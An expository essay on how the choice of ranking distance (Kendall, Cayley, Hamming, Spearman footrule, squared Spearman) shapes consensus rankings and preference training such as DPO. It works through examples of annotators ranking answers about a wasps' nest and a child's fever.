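# How the choice of ranking distance decides which human disagreements preference training respects

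## Rankings, distances and preference training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to favour the answers people like better. Annotators read several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and an algorithm uses these judgments to change the model. Annotators often disagree, so any method that merges their judgments has to weigh one disagreement against another. A ranking distance is a rule for doing this. It takes two rankings of the same answers and returns a number, which is zero if they match and larger the more they differ. Statisticians and voting theorists have several such rules, which give different results.

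Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest above the front door, and a language model produces five answers. Answer A recommends a pest controller and explains what the visit involves. B gives instructions for spraying the nest at dusk in thick clothing. C suggests leaving the nest until winter, when the colony dies. D is a refusal. E recommends burning the nest with petrol. One annotator ranks them A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. A second annotator prefers waiting until winter, thinks pest controllers are overpriced, and considers a refusal less useful than a dangerous suggestion, so ranks them C, B, A, E, D. How far apart are these two rankings?

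### Five distances

Marden (2024), in *The null distributions of popular distance functions for rank vectors*, tabulates seven popular distances between rankings and the largest value each can reach. Five of them follow. In the formulas, n is the number of answers, aᵢ is the place of answer i in one ranking, and bᵢ is its place in the other. Two small examples help distinguish the distances. The reversal compares A, B, C with C, B, A. The rotation compares A, B, C with B, C, A, so A drops from first to last and the other two each move up one place.

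Kendall distance is the number of pairs of answers that the two rankings put in opposite order:

K = number of pairs i < j with (aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ) < 0

The Kendall distance K also equals the fewest swaps of neighbouring answers needed to turn one ranking into the other. The reversal flips all three pairs, so K = 3. The rotation flips only the two pairs that include A, so K = 2. The largest possible value for n answers is n(n − 1)/2, which is 10 for five answers.

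Cayley distance is the fewest exchanges of any two answers, adjacent or not:

C = n − number of cycles

We find a cycle by starting with an answer, looking up its place in one ranking, and seeing which answer holds that place in the other ranking, then repeating these steps with each new answer until we return to the first. An answer with the same place in both rankings is a cycle by itself. The reversal takes one exchange (A with C), and the rotation takes two. The most exchanges any pair of rankings can need is n − 1, or 4 for five answers.

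Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the rankings hold different answers:

H = number of i with aᵢ ≠ bᵢ

The Hamming distance is 2 for the reversal, because B keeps its position, and 3 for the rotation. Its maximum is n, which is 5 here. It cannot be 1, because moving one answer changes the position of at least one other.

The Spearman footrule adds up how many places each answer has moved:

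F = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

It comes to 4 for the reversal and 4 for the rotation. The largest value is n²/2, rounded down, which makes 12.

The squared Spearman distance squares each move before adding:

S = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The reversal gives 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and the rotation 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The largest value for n items is n(n² − 1)/3, which is 40 for five items. Some papers call this quantity Spearman's rho, which is also the name of the correlation coefficient.

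Even with three answers, whether the reversal or the rotation is farther from A, B, C depends on the distance used. The reversal is farther under Kendall and squared Spearman distance, the rotation is farther under Cayley and Hamming distance, and the two are equally far under the footrule.

In the wasps' nest example, the two annotators' places are (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 1, 5, 4). The last column of the table comes from Marden's formulas for the average distance between two rankings drawn at random.

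| Distance | The two annotators | Largest value, five answers | Average for random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Cayley | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Hamming | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Spearman footrule | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Squared Spearman | 10 | 40 | 20 |

By Hamming distance, these two annotators agree no more than two random rankings would on average. By squared Spearman distance, they are only half as far apart as random rankings would be on average, because both place A, B and C above D and E, and no answer's position differs by more than two places.

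Hamming and Cayley distance do not change when the places in both rankings are shuffled in the same way, so they treat first place as no closer to second than to fifth. This is sensible for matching problems but odd for preferences. *Exchangeable random permutations with an application to Bayesian graph matching* (2026), for example, uses Cayley distance to summarize possible matchings. In *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) point out that two sequences that differ only by a swap of their first and last items may be close if they are positions on a genome, but far apart if they are someone's preferences. They recommend the footrule, Kendall or squared Spearman distance for preference data.

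The footrule, Kendall and Spearman distances tend to move together. Diaconis (1988), in the chapter *Examples of Data on Permutations and Homogeneous Spaces* and the one after it, shows that the footrule is never smaller than Kendall plus Cayley distance and never larger than twice Kendall distance. For the annotators above, the footrule equals the lower limit, 4 + 2 = 6. Marden adds that over random rankings the correlation between Kendall and squared Spearman distance approaches 1 as the list grows, while the correlation of either with Hamming or Cayley distance goes to zero. I would not rely on that correlation approaching 1 when the list has five answers and the rankings come from people, whose disagreements are not random.

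The distances also differ in how finely they separate rankings. According to Marden, for two random rankings of ten items, at least 99.9% of the probability falls on 6 values of the Hamming distance, 7 of Cayley distance, 20 of the footrule, 34 of Kendall distance and 147 of squared Spearman distance.

### Which of them are metrics

A metric is a distance that is zero only when the two rankings are identical, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Kendall, Cayley and Hamming distance and the footrule are all metrics. The squared Spearman distance is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, with three answers A, B and C, the squared Spearman distance is 2 from A, B, C to B, A, C and 2 from B, A, C to B, C, A, for a total of 4, but the direct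 distance from A, B, C to B, C, A is 6.

The squared Spearman distance between two rankings can be longer than a detour through a third, but never more than twice as long, as Cheng and Hadjicostas (2013) record in *Right-invariant generalized metrics applied to rank correlation coefficients*. They also record that its square root, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of places, is a proper metric. Statisticians use the squared version anyway because, as *Estimation in exponential families on permutations* (2013) explains, the algebra is easier and the result does not depend on how one labels the items. Many writers, including Diaconis, loosely call the squared version a metric.

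### The consensus ranking

A distance can be used to merge any number of rankings r₁ to r_m into a consensus ranking, which is the ranking c that minimizes the total distance d(r₁, c) + … + d(r_m, c). With Kendall distance, this is the Kemeny ranking, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 in *Mathematics without Numbers*. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) shows that with squared Spearman distance, the consensus ranking orders the items by average rank, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count.

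Different ways of combining rankings can put different answers on top. Diaconis gives an example with nineteen people and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Three people rank them X, Y, Z; four X, Z, Y; two Y, X, Z; four Y, Z, X; and six Z, Y, X. X has the most first places, with seven. Z beats each of the others ten to nine in a head-to-head vote. Y has the best average rank. The Kemeny ranking, which minimizes total Kendall distance, is Z, Y, X, with a total of 25 against 26 for Y, Z, X. Under squared Spearman distance, Y, Z, X does better, with a total of 66 against 68 for Z, Y, X. A system that shows only the top option would therefore show Z under Kendall distance and Y under squared Spearman distance.

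A theorem that Diaconis reports, proved by Young and Levenglick in 1978, gives a serious argument for Kendall distance. It concerns three demands on a rule for merging rankings. The names of the options should make no difference. If two panels separately arrive at the same ranking, pooling them should not change it. And the rule should never place one option directly above another that a majority prefers to it. Only the Kemeny rule meets all three demands. Average rank breaks the last one in the example, since it puts Y directly above Z although ten of the nineteen prefer Z. A defender of average rank can reply that a majority of ten to nine need not settle the matter, because the size of the gaps between places is evidence too.

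### The Mallows model

A distance can also serve as a theory of how people come to disagree. The Mallows model supposes that there is one central ranking and that other rankings become exponentially rarer with their distance from it:

P(ranking) = φ^d(ranking, centre) / Z

Here φ is the dispersion, between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. When φ is near 0, almost everyone reports the central ranking, and when φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses this form. *Mallows permutation models with $L^1$ and $L^2$ distances I* (Zhong, 2021) and other papers use exp(−β·d), which is equivalent when φ = exp(−β).

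The dispersion φ of a Mallows model means little unless the distance is also specified. With three answers, φ = 0.5 and Kendall distance, the central ranking has a probability of 38% and its exact reversal 4.8%. With Cayley distance, the probabilities are 33% and 17%, so about one person in six would be expected to reverse the central ranking. With squared Spearman distance, they are 65% and 0.25%, which makes a complete reversal very rare.

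If people's rankings are independent draws from a Mallows model, the probability of the whole collection is φ raised to the total distance from the centre, divided by a constant that does not depend on the centre. For any φ below 1, the most likely centre is therefore the ranking with the smallest total distance, which is the consensus ranking. Anyone who computes a consensus ranking is acting as though people err in the way the corresponding Mallows model describes.

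The distances are older than the model. Sørensen and colleagues trace Cayley distance to 1849, the squared Spearman distance to 1904, the footrule to 1906, Kendall distance to 1938 and Hamming distance to 1950. Spearman and Kendall wanted to measure the correlation between two orderings. In 1957 Colin Mallows showed how two of the distances could arise from human error. In his account, a person compares the items two at a time, sometimes wrongly, and we keep only the sets of comparisons that form a consistent ranking. If the chance of an error is the same for every pair, the rankings follow the model with Kendall distance. An error rate of one in three, for example, gives a dispersion of one half. If instead the odds of getting a pair right grow exponentially with the number of places between the items, the rankings follow the model with squared Spearman distance. Diaconis extended the model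 to other distances in 1988.

The choice between Kendall and squared Spearman distance depends partly on whether people confuse the best answer with the worst as easily as they confuse neighbours. It seems obvious that they don't, at least when the answers differ in quality by roughly even steps. Convenience has favoured Kendall distance instead. Sørensen and colleagues note that the constant Z has an exact formula for Kendall, Cayley and Hamming distance, but not for the footrule or squared Spearman distance, where researchers use tables and approximations for long lists. In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Alimohammadi and Asgari include language model alignment among the model's applications and observe that existing methods mostly fix one distance in advance, such as Kendall's.

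### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. To learn from such marks, one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

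P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and about a 95% chance if it is 3. The odds also grow exponentially with a gap in Mallows's account of squared Spearman distance, but that gap is a number of places in a ranking rather than a difference in scores, which can be any size.

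A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the comparisons. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt does not change it.

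Next, developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying from the model they started from, the reference model. In symbols, they maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model under training, π_ref the reference model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, and because without it the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

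This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

After training, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model produces answers A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the trained model produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the user almost always sees A.

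Nobody can use the formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, which they call direct preference optimization, or DPO. Solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and one can write the loss for each comparison in terms of the language model alone:

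−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Minimizing the Direct Preference Optimization loss trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the main advantages. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model's current ordering of the pair is more wrong.

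### Where a distance comes in

None of these formulas contains a ranking distance, and most training data provide little from which to compute one. A typical data set has one pair of answers per prompt, with the preferred answer marked, and no second ranking to compare it with. When an annotator ranks five answers instead, the ranking yields ten pairs, and the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, can use the whole ranking.

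The distance usually enters earlier, through the rule that merges annotators' judgments. Developers who settle each pair by majority vote are following Kendall distance. If the majorities fit together into a ranking, that ranking is the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total Kendall distance to the annotators' rankings. Developers who average the places that annotators gave each answer are following squared Spearman distance. Both groups have decided how large each disagreement is, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

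Breaking rankings into pairs already discards how many answers stood between the two in each pair. The two annotators in the wasps' nest example agree on six of their ten pairs and contradict each other on four, so their Kendall distance is four. One contradiction concerns A and C, which are two places apart, and another concerns D and E, which are neighbours. The pairwise data records both in the same way, as a pair of opposing labels.

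A ranking distance can also enter preference training through the loss, which fixes how a gap between two answers becomes a probability. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes that step explicit by replacing the Bradley-Terry assumption with a Mallows model and deriving one loss from Kendall distance and another from squared Spearman distance. Finding the central ranking of all possible answers would be infeasible, so the method treats an answer's position in that ranking as a negative reward and substitutes the DPO expression for the reward. Training then never has to find the central ranking or measure anyone's distance from it.

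## Five answers, several disagreements: what each distance charges and concludes

The reference is the first annotator's ranking of the wasps' nest answers: A, B, C, D, E, from the pest controller down to the petrol. Suppose four more annotators each depart from it in one way. One would rather spray the nest than pay a pest controller, and swaps the top two answers. Another dislikes refusals even more than petrol, and swaps the bottom two. A third swaps the top answer with the bottom one. The last puts the petrol first and leaves the other four in order, so each drops one place.

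### Four disagreements and their prices

The table shows the distance between each annotator's ranking and the reference. The brackets show that distance as a share of the largest possible distance for five answers.

| Annotator's ranking | Kendall | Cayley | Hamming | Footrule | Squared Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, A, C, D, E (top two swapped) | 1 (10%) | 1 (25%) | 2 (40%) | 2 (17%) | 2 (5%) |
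| A, B, C, E, D (bottom two swapped) | 1 (10%) | 1 (25%) | 2 (40%) | 2 (17%) | 2 (5%) |
| E, B, C, D, A (best and worst exchanged) | 7 (70%) | 1 (25%) | 2 (40%) | 8 (67%) | 32 (80%) |
| E, A, B, C, D (worst moved to the top) | 4 (40%) | 4 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 8 (67%) | 20 (50%) |

Swapping A and E reverses the order of seven pairs, because E moves above all four other answers and A also falls below B, C and D. One swap restores the reference ranking, and only the first and last positions hold different answers. A and E each move four places, so the footrule distance is 4 + 4 = 8 and the squared Spearman distance is 16 + 16 = 32.

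When E moves to the top and the rest shift down, only the four pairs that include E change order. Every position holds a different answer than before. The move is a single cycle of all five answers, so the Cayley distance is 5 − 1 = 4. The footrule is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the squared Spearman distance is 16 + 4 = 20.

Under Kendall and squared Spearman distance, exchanging the pest controller with the petrol puts an annotator further from the reference than moving the petrol to first place and keeping the others in order. Under the footrule, the two changes are equal. Under Cayley and Hamming distance, the exchange is no worse than a swap of neighbours, while moving only the petrol puts the annotator as far from the reference as possible. A complete reversal, E, D, C, B, A, is closer, with a Cayley distance of 2 and a Hamming distance of 4. I find it hard to think of preferences for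 which that would be sensible.

The same calculations for n answers give these formulas:

| Disagreement | Kendall | Cayley | Hamming | Footrule | Squared Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neighbours swapped | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best and worst exchanged | 2n − 3 | 1 | 2 | 2(n − 1) | 2(n − 1)² |
| Worst moved to the top | n − 1 | n − 1 | n | 2(n − 1) | n(n − 1) |

For answers in the middle of a list, k + 1 replaces n, where k is the number of places an answer moves. For example, swapping two answers three places apart gives a Kendall distance of 5 and a squared Spearman distance of 18.

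A consensus ranking minimizes a sum of distances, so the weight of one disagreement relative to another is the ratio of their distances. Under squared Spearman distance with five answers, one annotator who exchanges the best and the worst adds as much to the sum as 16 annotators who each swap two adjacent answers. This ratio is 7 for Kendall distance, 4 for the footrule, and 1 for Cayley and Hamming distance. With ten answers, it rises to 81 for squared Spearman distance, 17 for Kendall distance and 9 for the footrule, but stays at 1 for Cayley and Hamming distance.

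### Top and bottom, near and far

If the system shows only its first choice, swapping the top two answers changes what the user receives, but swapping the bottom two does not. Both swaps are the same size under all five distances. Diaconis (1988), in *Group Representations in Probability and Statistics*, notes that these distances stay the same when one numbers the places from the bottom instead of the top. This renumbering turns a swap at the top into a swap at the bottom, so the two must be the same size.

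Kendall distance gives every pairwise disagreement equal weight, which follows from conditions that look harmless. In *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation*, Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012) start from four conditions that Kemeny set for a distance. It should be a metric. Renaming the answers should not change it. The smallest distance between two different rankings should be 1, which only fixes the unit. Finally, if a ranking agrees with at least one of two others on every pair of answers, it lies between them, and its distances to the two should sum to the distance between them.

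Now let x be the price of swapping first and second place, and y the price of swapping second and third. There are two ways to get from C, B, A, D, E to A, B, C, D, E by swapping neighbours:

- C, B, A → B, C, A → B, A, C → A, B, C, which costs x + y + x
- C, B, A → C, A, B → A, C, B → A, B, C, which costs y + x + y

D and E stay where they are. Every intermediate ranking lies between the two ends, so both sums must equal the distance between those ends. Hence 2x + y = x + 2y, so x = y. The same argument works for the next three places, and so on down the list. Every swap of neighbours therefore counts as a distance of 1, and the distance has to be Kendall's. Farnoud and colleagues show that Kemeny's fifth demand, that it should not matter where in a ranking a reordered block stands, is redundant.

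A developer who wants the top to count for more has to give up one of the four demands. The natural choice is the one about lines, as it is for researchers who have built distances that weight the top. In *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance Axioms, Aggregation, and Approximation*, Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) list two main shortcomings of Kendall distance. One is that it ignores where in the ranking a swap happens. They point to web search, where clicks drop much more from the first result to the second than they do further down. The other is that it treats all alternatives alike. In the wasps' nest example, swapping the refusal and the petrol answer adds as much distance as swapping two harmless answers, however bad the developer thinks the petrol answer is.

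Cayley and Hamming distance also do not depend on how far an answer moved, because they stay the same when the positions in both rankings are shuffled in the same way. For example, exchanging the best and worst answers in the reference A, B, C, D, E gives E, B, C, D, A. Swapping the second and fifth positions in both rankings then gives A, E, C, D, B and E, A, C, D, B, which differ only by a swap of the first two answers. Any distance that the shuffle leaves unchanged must therefore assign the same value to an exchange of best and worst as to a swap of neighbours.

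In an exercise, Diaconis averages the footrule over all shuffles of the positions and gets the Hamming distance times a constant. With five answers, the constant is 2 because two different positions are on average two places apart. The averaging removes information about which positions are near each other, leaving only a count of the answers whose positions differ.

### How the footrule and Kendall distance constrain each other

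The limits that Kendall and Cayley distance set on the footrule form the Diaconis-Graham inequality, which Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977:

K + C ≤ F ≤ 2K

The footrule is at most 2K, because K swaps of neighbours are enough to turn one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two answers by one place each, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule.

The lower limit is harder to prove. *Notes on the combinatorial fundamentals of algebra* (2020) gives a hint for proving a slightly weaker version, K ≤ F. In each pair that the annotator reversed, let X be the answer that stood higher in the reference and Y the other. The pair is assigned to X if X fell to Y's old place or below it, and to Y otherwise. An answer that fell k places is assigned at most k pairs, because the other answer in each pair must have come from one of the k places below its old position, down to and including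 its new one. An answer that rose k places is assigned at most k − 1 pairs, because the other answer in each pair must have landed strictly between its new place and its old one. So no answer is assigned more pairs than the number of places it moved, and the number of reversed pairs cannot exceed the sum of the moves.

Swapping two neighbours reaches both limits, and so does moving the worst answer to the top, where 4 + 4 = 8 = 2 × 4. Exchanging the best and the worst reaches only the lower limit, since 7 + 1 = 8 but 2 × 7 = 14. Archer, Geary and Laudone (2024) explain in *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations* that a ranking reaches the upper limit when no three answers are in fully reversed order. Exchanging the best and the worst gives E, B, C, D, A, which contains the reversed triple E, B, A. They also count the rankings that reach both limits and find that the counts are every second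 Fibonacci number. For five answers, the count is 34 of the 120 possible rankings.

For short lists, the footrule usually equals its lower limit. In Diaconis's table of the 24 rankings of four items, it does so for 23. The exception is C, D, A, B, in which the top and bottom halves are swapped. Its Kendall distance from A, B, C, D is 4 and its Cayley distance is 2, so the lower limit is 6, but its footrule is 8.

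### The Kemeny ranking

The total Kendall distance from a candidate ranking to the annotators' rankings is the number of annotators who disagree with the candidate's order for a pair of answers, added up over all pairs. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total. If more than half of the annotators rank A first, a majority prefers A to every other answer, so the Kemeny ranking must put A first, because moving A to the top from any lower place would reduce the total.

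Finding the Kemeny ranking can be hard. Aveni and colleagues recall that the problem is NP-hard even with only four voters, which means that no known method is fast for every long list. For five answers this hardly matters, because a computer can try all 120 rankings at once. For long lists, the Diaconis-Graham inequality provides a substitute. Let f be the consensus ranking under the footrule, which computers can find quickly, and k the Kemeny ranking. Then

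total K of f ≤ total F of f ≤ total F of k ≤ 2 × total K of k

The first and last steps follow from the inequality, and the middle one holds because f has the smallest total footrule. So f overrules at most twice the minimum possible number of judgments. Adopting the ranking of a randomly chosen annotator also overrules at most twice the minimum on average, and ordering the answers by average rank overrules at most five times the minimum.

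These guarantees apply to the total distance, so the top answer can still differ from one distance to another. In the example of the nineteen people who ranked X, Y and Z, the Kemeny ranking was Z, Y, X, which overruled one fewer judgment than Y, Z, X. The two rankings tie at 44 under the footrule. Hamming distance favours Z, Y, X, with a total of 32 against 33, and Cayley distance favours Y, Z, X, with 18 against 19. With margins this small, one annotator changing their mind could decide which answer a user sees.

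### When more than half share a ranking

The choice between Kendall, Cayley and Hamming distance and the footrule makes no difference when more than half of the annotators give exactly the same ranking. All four return that ranking, and so does every other metric.

To prove it, let m be the number of annotators and let h of them, more than half, share the ranking r. Compare r with any other ranking c. Choosing c instead of r costs each of the h annotators d(r, c), because their distance rises from zero. It may bring the others closer, but the triangle inequality limits the gain. For an annotator with ranking s,

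d(s, r) ≤ d(s, c) + d(c, r)

so choosing c can save that annotator at most d(c, r). The total therefore changes by at least

h · d(r, c) − (m − h) · d(r, c) = (2h − m) · d(r, c)

which is positive whenever h is more than half of m. No other ranking can do as well as r. If exactly half of the annotators share r, it still has the smallest total, but other rankings may tie with it.

The proof doesn't depend on r, s and c being rankings. They could be towns, and people who study where to put warehouses have known the result for decades. Goldman and Witzgall (1970), in *A Localization Theorem for Optimal Facility Placement*, proved a version for regions, in which a region that contains at least half of the customers and meets a further condition also contains a best location. *Asymmetric distances, semidirected networks and majority in Fermat–Weber problems* (2009) describes the version for single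 points as classical and extends it to distances that differ by direction, where a bare majority is no longer enough.

A minority can therefore be as far from the result as possible. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) point out that the Kemeny ranking may be the exact reverse of one held by just under half of the voters. Five answers have 120 possible rankings, so more than half of the annotators will probably rarely agree on exactly the same one unless they follow detailed instructions. But this case shows most clearly how the triangle inequality affects a minority, and what happens without it.

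### Six against five

Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a small child's fever, and eleven annotators rank five answers. Six find A the clearest and rank the answers A, B, C, D, E. The other five agree on the order of B, C, D and E but think A recommends an unsafe dose, so they rank the answers B, C, D, E, A.

Since everyone agrees on the order of B, C, D and E, the question is where to put A. The table shows the total distance to all eleven annotators for each position of A.

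| Merged ranking | Kendall | Cayley | Hamming | Footrule | Squared Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D, E | **20** | **20** | **25** | **40** | 100 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 21 | 21 | 32 | 42 | 72 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 22 | 22 | 33 | 44 | **66** |
| B, C, D, A, E | 23 | 23 | 34 | 46 | 82 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 24 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 120 |

All four metrics put A first, as the proof requires. Squared Spearman distance puts B first and A third.

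Under Kendall distance, moving A down one place takes the merged ranking one step further from each of the six annotators who rank A first and one step closer to each of the five who rank it last. Each move therefore adds 6 − 5 = 1 to the total distance, so A stays in first place, where the larger group puts it. Under squared Spearman distance, the size of the change depends on A's current place. Moving A from first to second adds 2 for each of the six, or 12 in all. It subtracts 8 for each of the five, or 40 in all, because their distance falls from 20 to 12. Moving A from second to third adds 24 and subtracts 30. Moving it to fourth would add 36 and subtract 20, so A stays in third place.

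This happens because the distance violates the triangle inequality. The two groups' rankings are 20 apart, but B, C, A, D, E is only 6 from each, for a total of 12, which makes it a good compromise.

Under the metrics, six of the eleven annotators would have to object to remove A from the top, but under squared Spearman distance three are enough. With n answers, A loses first place to B under squared Spearman distance when more than one in n annotators ranks A last and keeps the others in the same order. To guarantee that its ranking prevails whatever the others do, the larger group needs more than (n − 1)/n of the votes, or more than 80% for five answers.

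The result under squared Spearman distance depends on how many other answers the annotators saw, which weakens the argument for using it to take account of safety objections. If they had ranked only A and B, six votes to five would have kept A first under this distance too. Adding C, D and E puts B first, although all eleven annotators consider these three worse than B, only because the extra answers widen the gap between B and A in the rankings of the five who object.

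If six annotators rank A last because they think it is unsafe and five rank it first, squared Spearman distance again gives B, C, A, D, E. The metrics would give B, C, D, E, A. Under squared Spearman distance, the minority has raised A from last to third. The system shows B in either case, but anyone who trains on the whole ranking would teach the model that A is better than D and E.

### Why squaring leads to average rank

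Since the squared Spearman consensus orders the answers by average rank, nobody has to search for it. The proof in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) begins by allowing the merged places to be any numbers, including fractions. Let aᵢᵥ be the place of answer i in annotator v's ranking, and cᵢ its merged place. The total distance is

Σᵥ Σᵢ (aᵢᵥ − cᵢ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to cᵢ to zero gives −2 Σᵥ (aᵢᵥ − cᵢ) = 0, so cᵢ is the average of the places the annotators gave answer i. The function is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum.

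For the fever answers, the averages are 31/11 for A, 17/11 for B, 28/11 for C, 39/11 for D and 50/11 for E, or about 2.8, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. These are not places in a ranking, which have to be the whole numbers from 1 to 5. To get from one to the other, expand the square. The sum of the squared merged places is the same for every ranking (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55), and so is the sum for each annotator. Only the cross term depends on the choice of ranking, and the total distance is smallest when

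Σᵢ cᵢ · (average place of i)

is largest. Suppose a merged ranking puts i below j although i has the better average. Exchanging the two then lowers the total distance by

2m × (difference between their merged places) × (difference between their averages)

where m is again the number of annotators. Take A, C, B, D, E, for example, which has A in first place and B in third. Exchanging them lowers the total by 2 × 11 × 2 × 14/11 = 56, from 122 to 66. One can go on making such exchanges until the answers stand in the order of their averages. The result is B, C, A, D, E.

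This is the Borda count, and Bradley-Terry training produces the same order when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Paul Feigin and Ayala Cohen pointed out the result for the Mallows model in 1978. According to *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, later work overlooked it and kept searching through the possible rankings, which becomes impractical as the list grows.

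The footrule has a similar shortcut, but it uses the median place rather than the average, because the median minimizes a sum of absolute differences. In the fever example, the median place of A is 1, since six of the eleven annotators put it there. If the other five move A from second place to last, the average changes but the median does not. For longer or more varied sets of rankings, several answers can have the same median place, so one still has to decide which answer gets which place.

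But the average does not always favour a compromise. Suppose six annotators rank the answers A, B, C, D, E and five rank them in exactly the opposite order. The places given to each answer add up to 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 respectively, so ordering the answers by average place gives A, B, C, D, E, which is the majority's exact ranking. Squared Spearman distance helps a minority that feels strongly about one answer, if a difference of many places is a sign of strong feeling, but it does not guarantee a minority any particular share of influence.

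### Squaring Kendall distance instead

The rule that Lederer and colleagues call Squared Kemeny does more for minorities in general. It minimizes the sum of squared Kendall distances. Kemeny proposed it in 1959 along with minimizing the sum of the unsquared distances, and he called the squared version the mean and the other the median. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick dismissed the mean in 1978 because it can go against majorities. Lederer and colleagues say almost everyone has ignored it since, and they think the dismissal was too quick.

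In the fever example, the sum of squared Kendall distances is 80 with A in first place, 51 in second, 44 in third, 59 in fourth and 96 in last. The rule therefore gives B, C, A, D, E, the same ranking as the average. Squaring produces the compromise here, without any need to measure places.

Lederer and colleagues prove that when two groups of voters have different rankings, the rule divides the disputed pairs in proportion to group size, apart from rounding. The six voters and the five voters disagree on four pairs, all of which include A. Their proportional shares are 2.2 and 1.8 pairs, which round to two each, and each group wins two in the ranking B, C, A, D, E. When the two groups have exactly opposite rankings, they disagree on all ten pairs and win five each, whereas average rank gave all ten to the six.

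The argument for this starts with a user who sorts hotels on a website 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. The ordinary Kemeny rule would rank the hotels by price alone, and the other two criteria would have no effect. The authors want a criterion with 51% of the weight to have 51% of the influence. They accept that majorities should prevail in elections and when voters are making noisy estimates of a true ranking. The fever example partly involves such an estimate, since the dose is either safe or not. But a majority is good evidence about a fact only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Six annotators who liked the writing and did not check the dose provide no evidence that it is safe.

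Proportionality also works less well for systems that show only one answer, because the distance counts a swap at the top of a ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. Lederer and colleagues merge two rankings of six hotels in New Haven, one by price and one by user score, which disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the merged ranking follows the price order on seven of these pairs and the score order on three. With 90% on price, it follows the score order on only one pair. In their table this is the top pair, so the hotel that was first by price drops to second. Either of two other swaps, both in the lower half of the list, would have satisfied the rule equally well. A tie-breaking convention therefore decided whether the 10% weight changed the first hotel or made a change lower down that most users would not notice.

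### Majorities in a circle

In the examples so far, two groups shared most of their opinions. In this one, three annotators rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all three.

The six possible merged rankings fall into two groups with the same totals:

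| Merged ranking | Kendall | Cayley | Hamming | Footrule | Squared Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B | **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| A, C, B or B, A, C or C, B, A | 5 | **3** | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Kendall distance selects the three rankings that the annotators gave. Each is at distance 0 from one annotator's ranking and 2 from the other two, and goes against only one of the three majorities, the fewest possible here. Cayley distance selects the other three rankings, because each is one exchange away from every annotator's ranking. Nobody gave these rankings, and each goes against two of the three majorities. For example, A, C, B puts A above C and C above B, although two of the three annotators prefer the opposite in each case.

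Hamming distance, the footrule and squared Spearman distance do not distinguish among the six rankings. For squared Spearman distance, this is because every answer has an average place of exactly 2.

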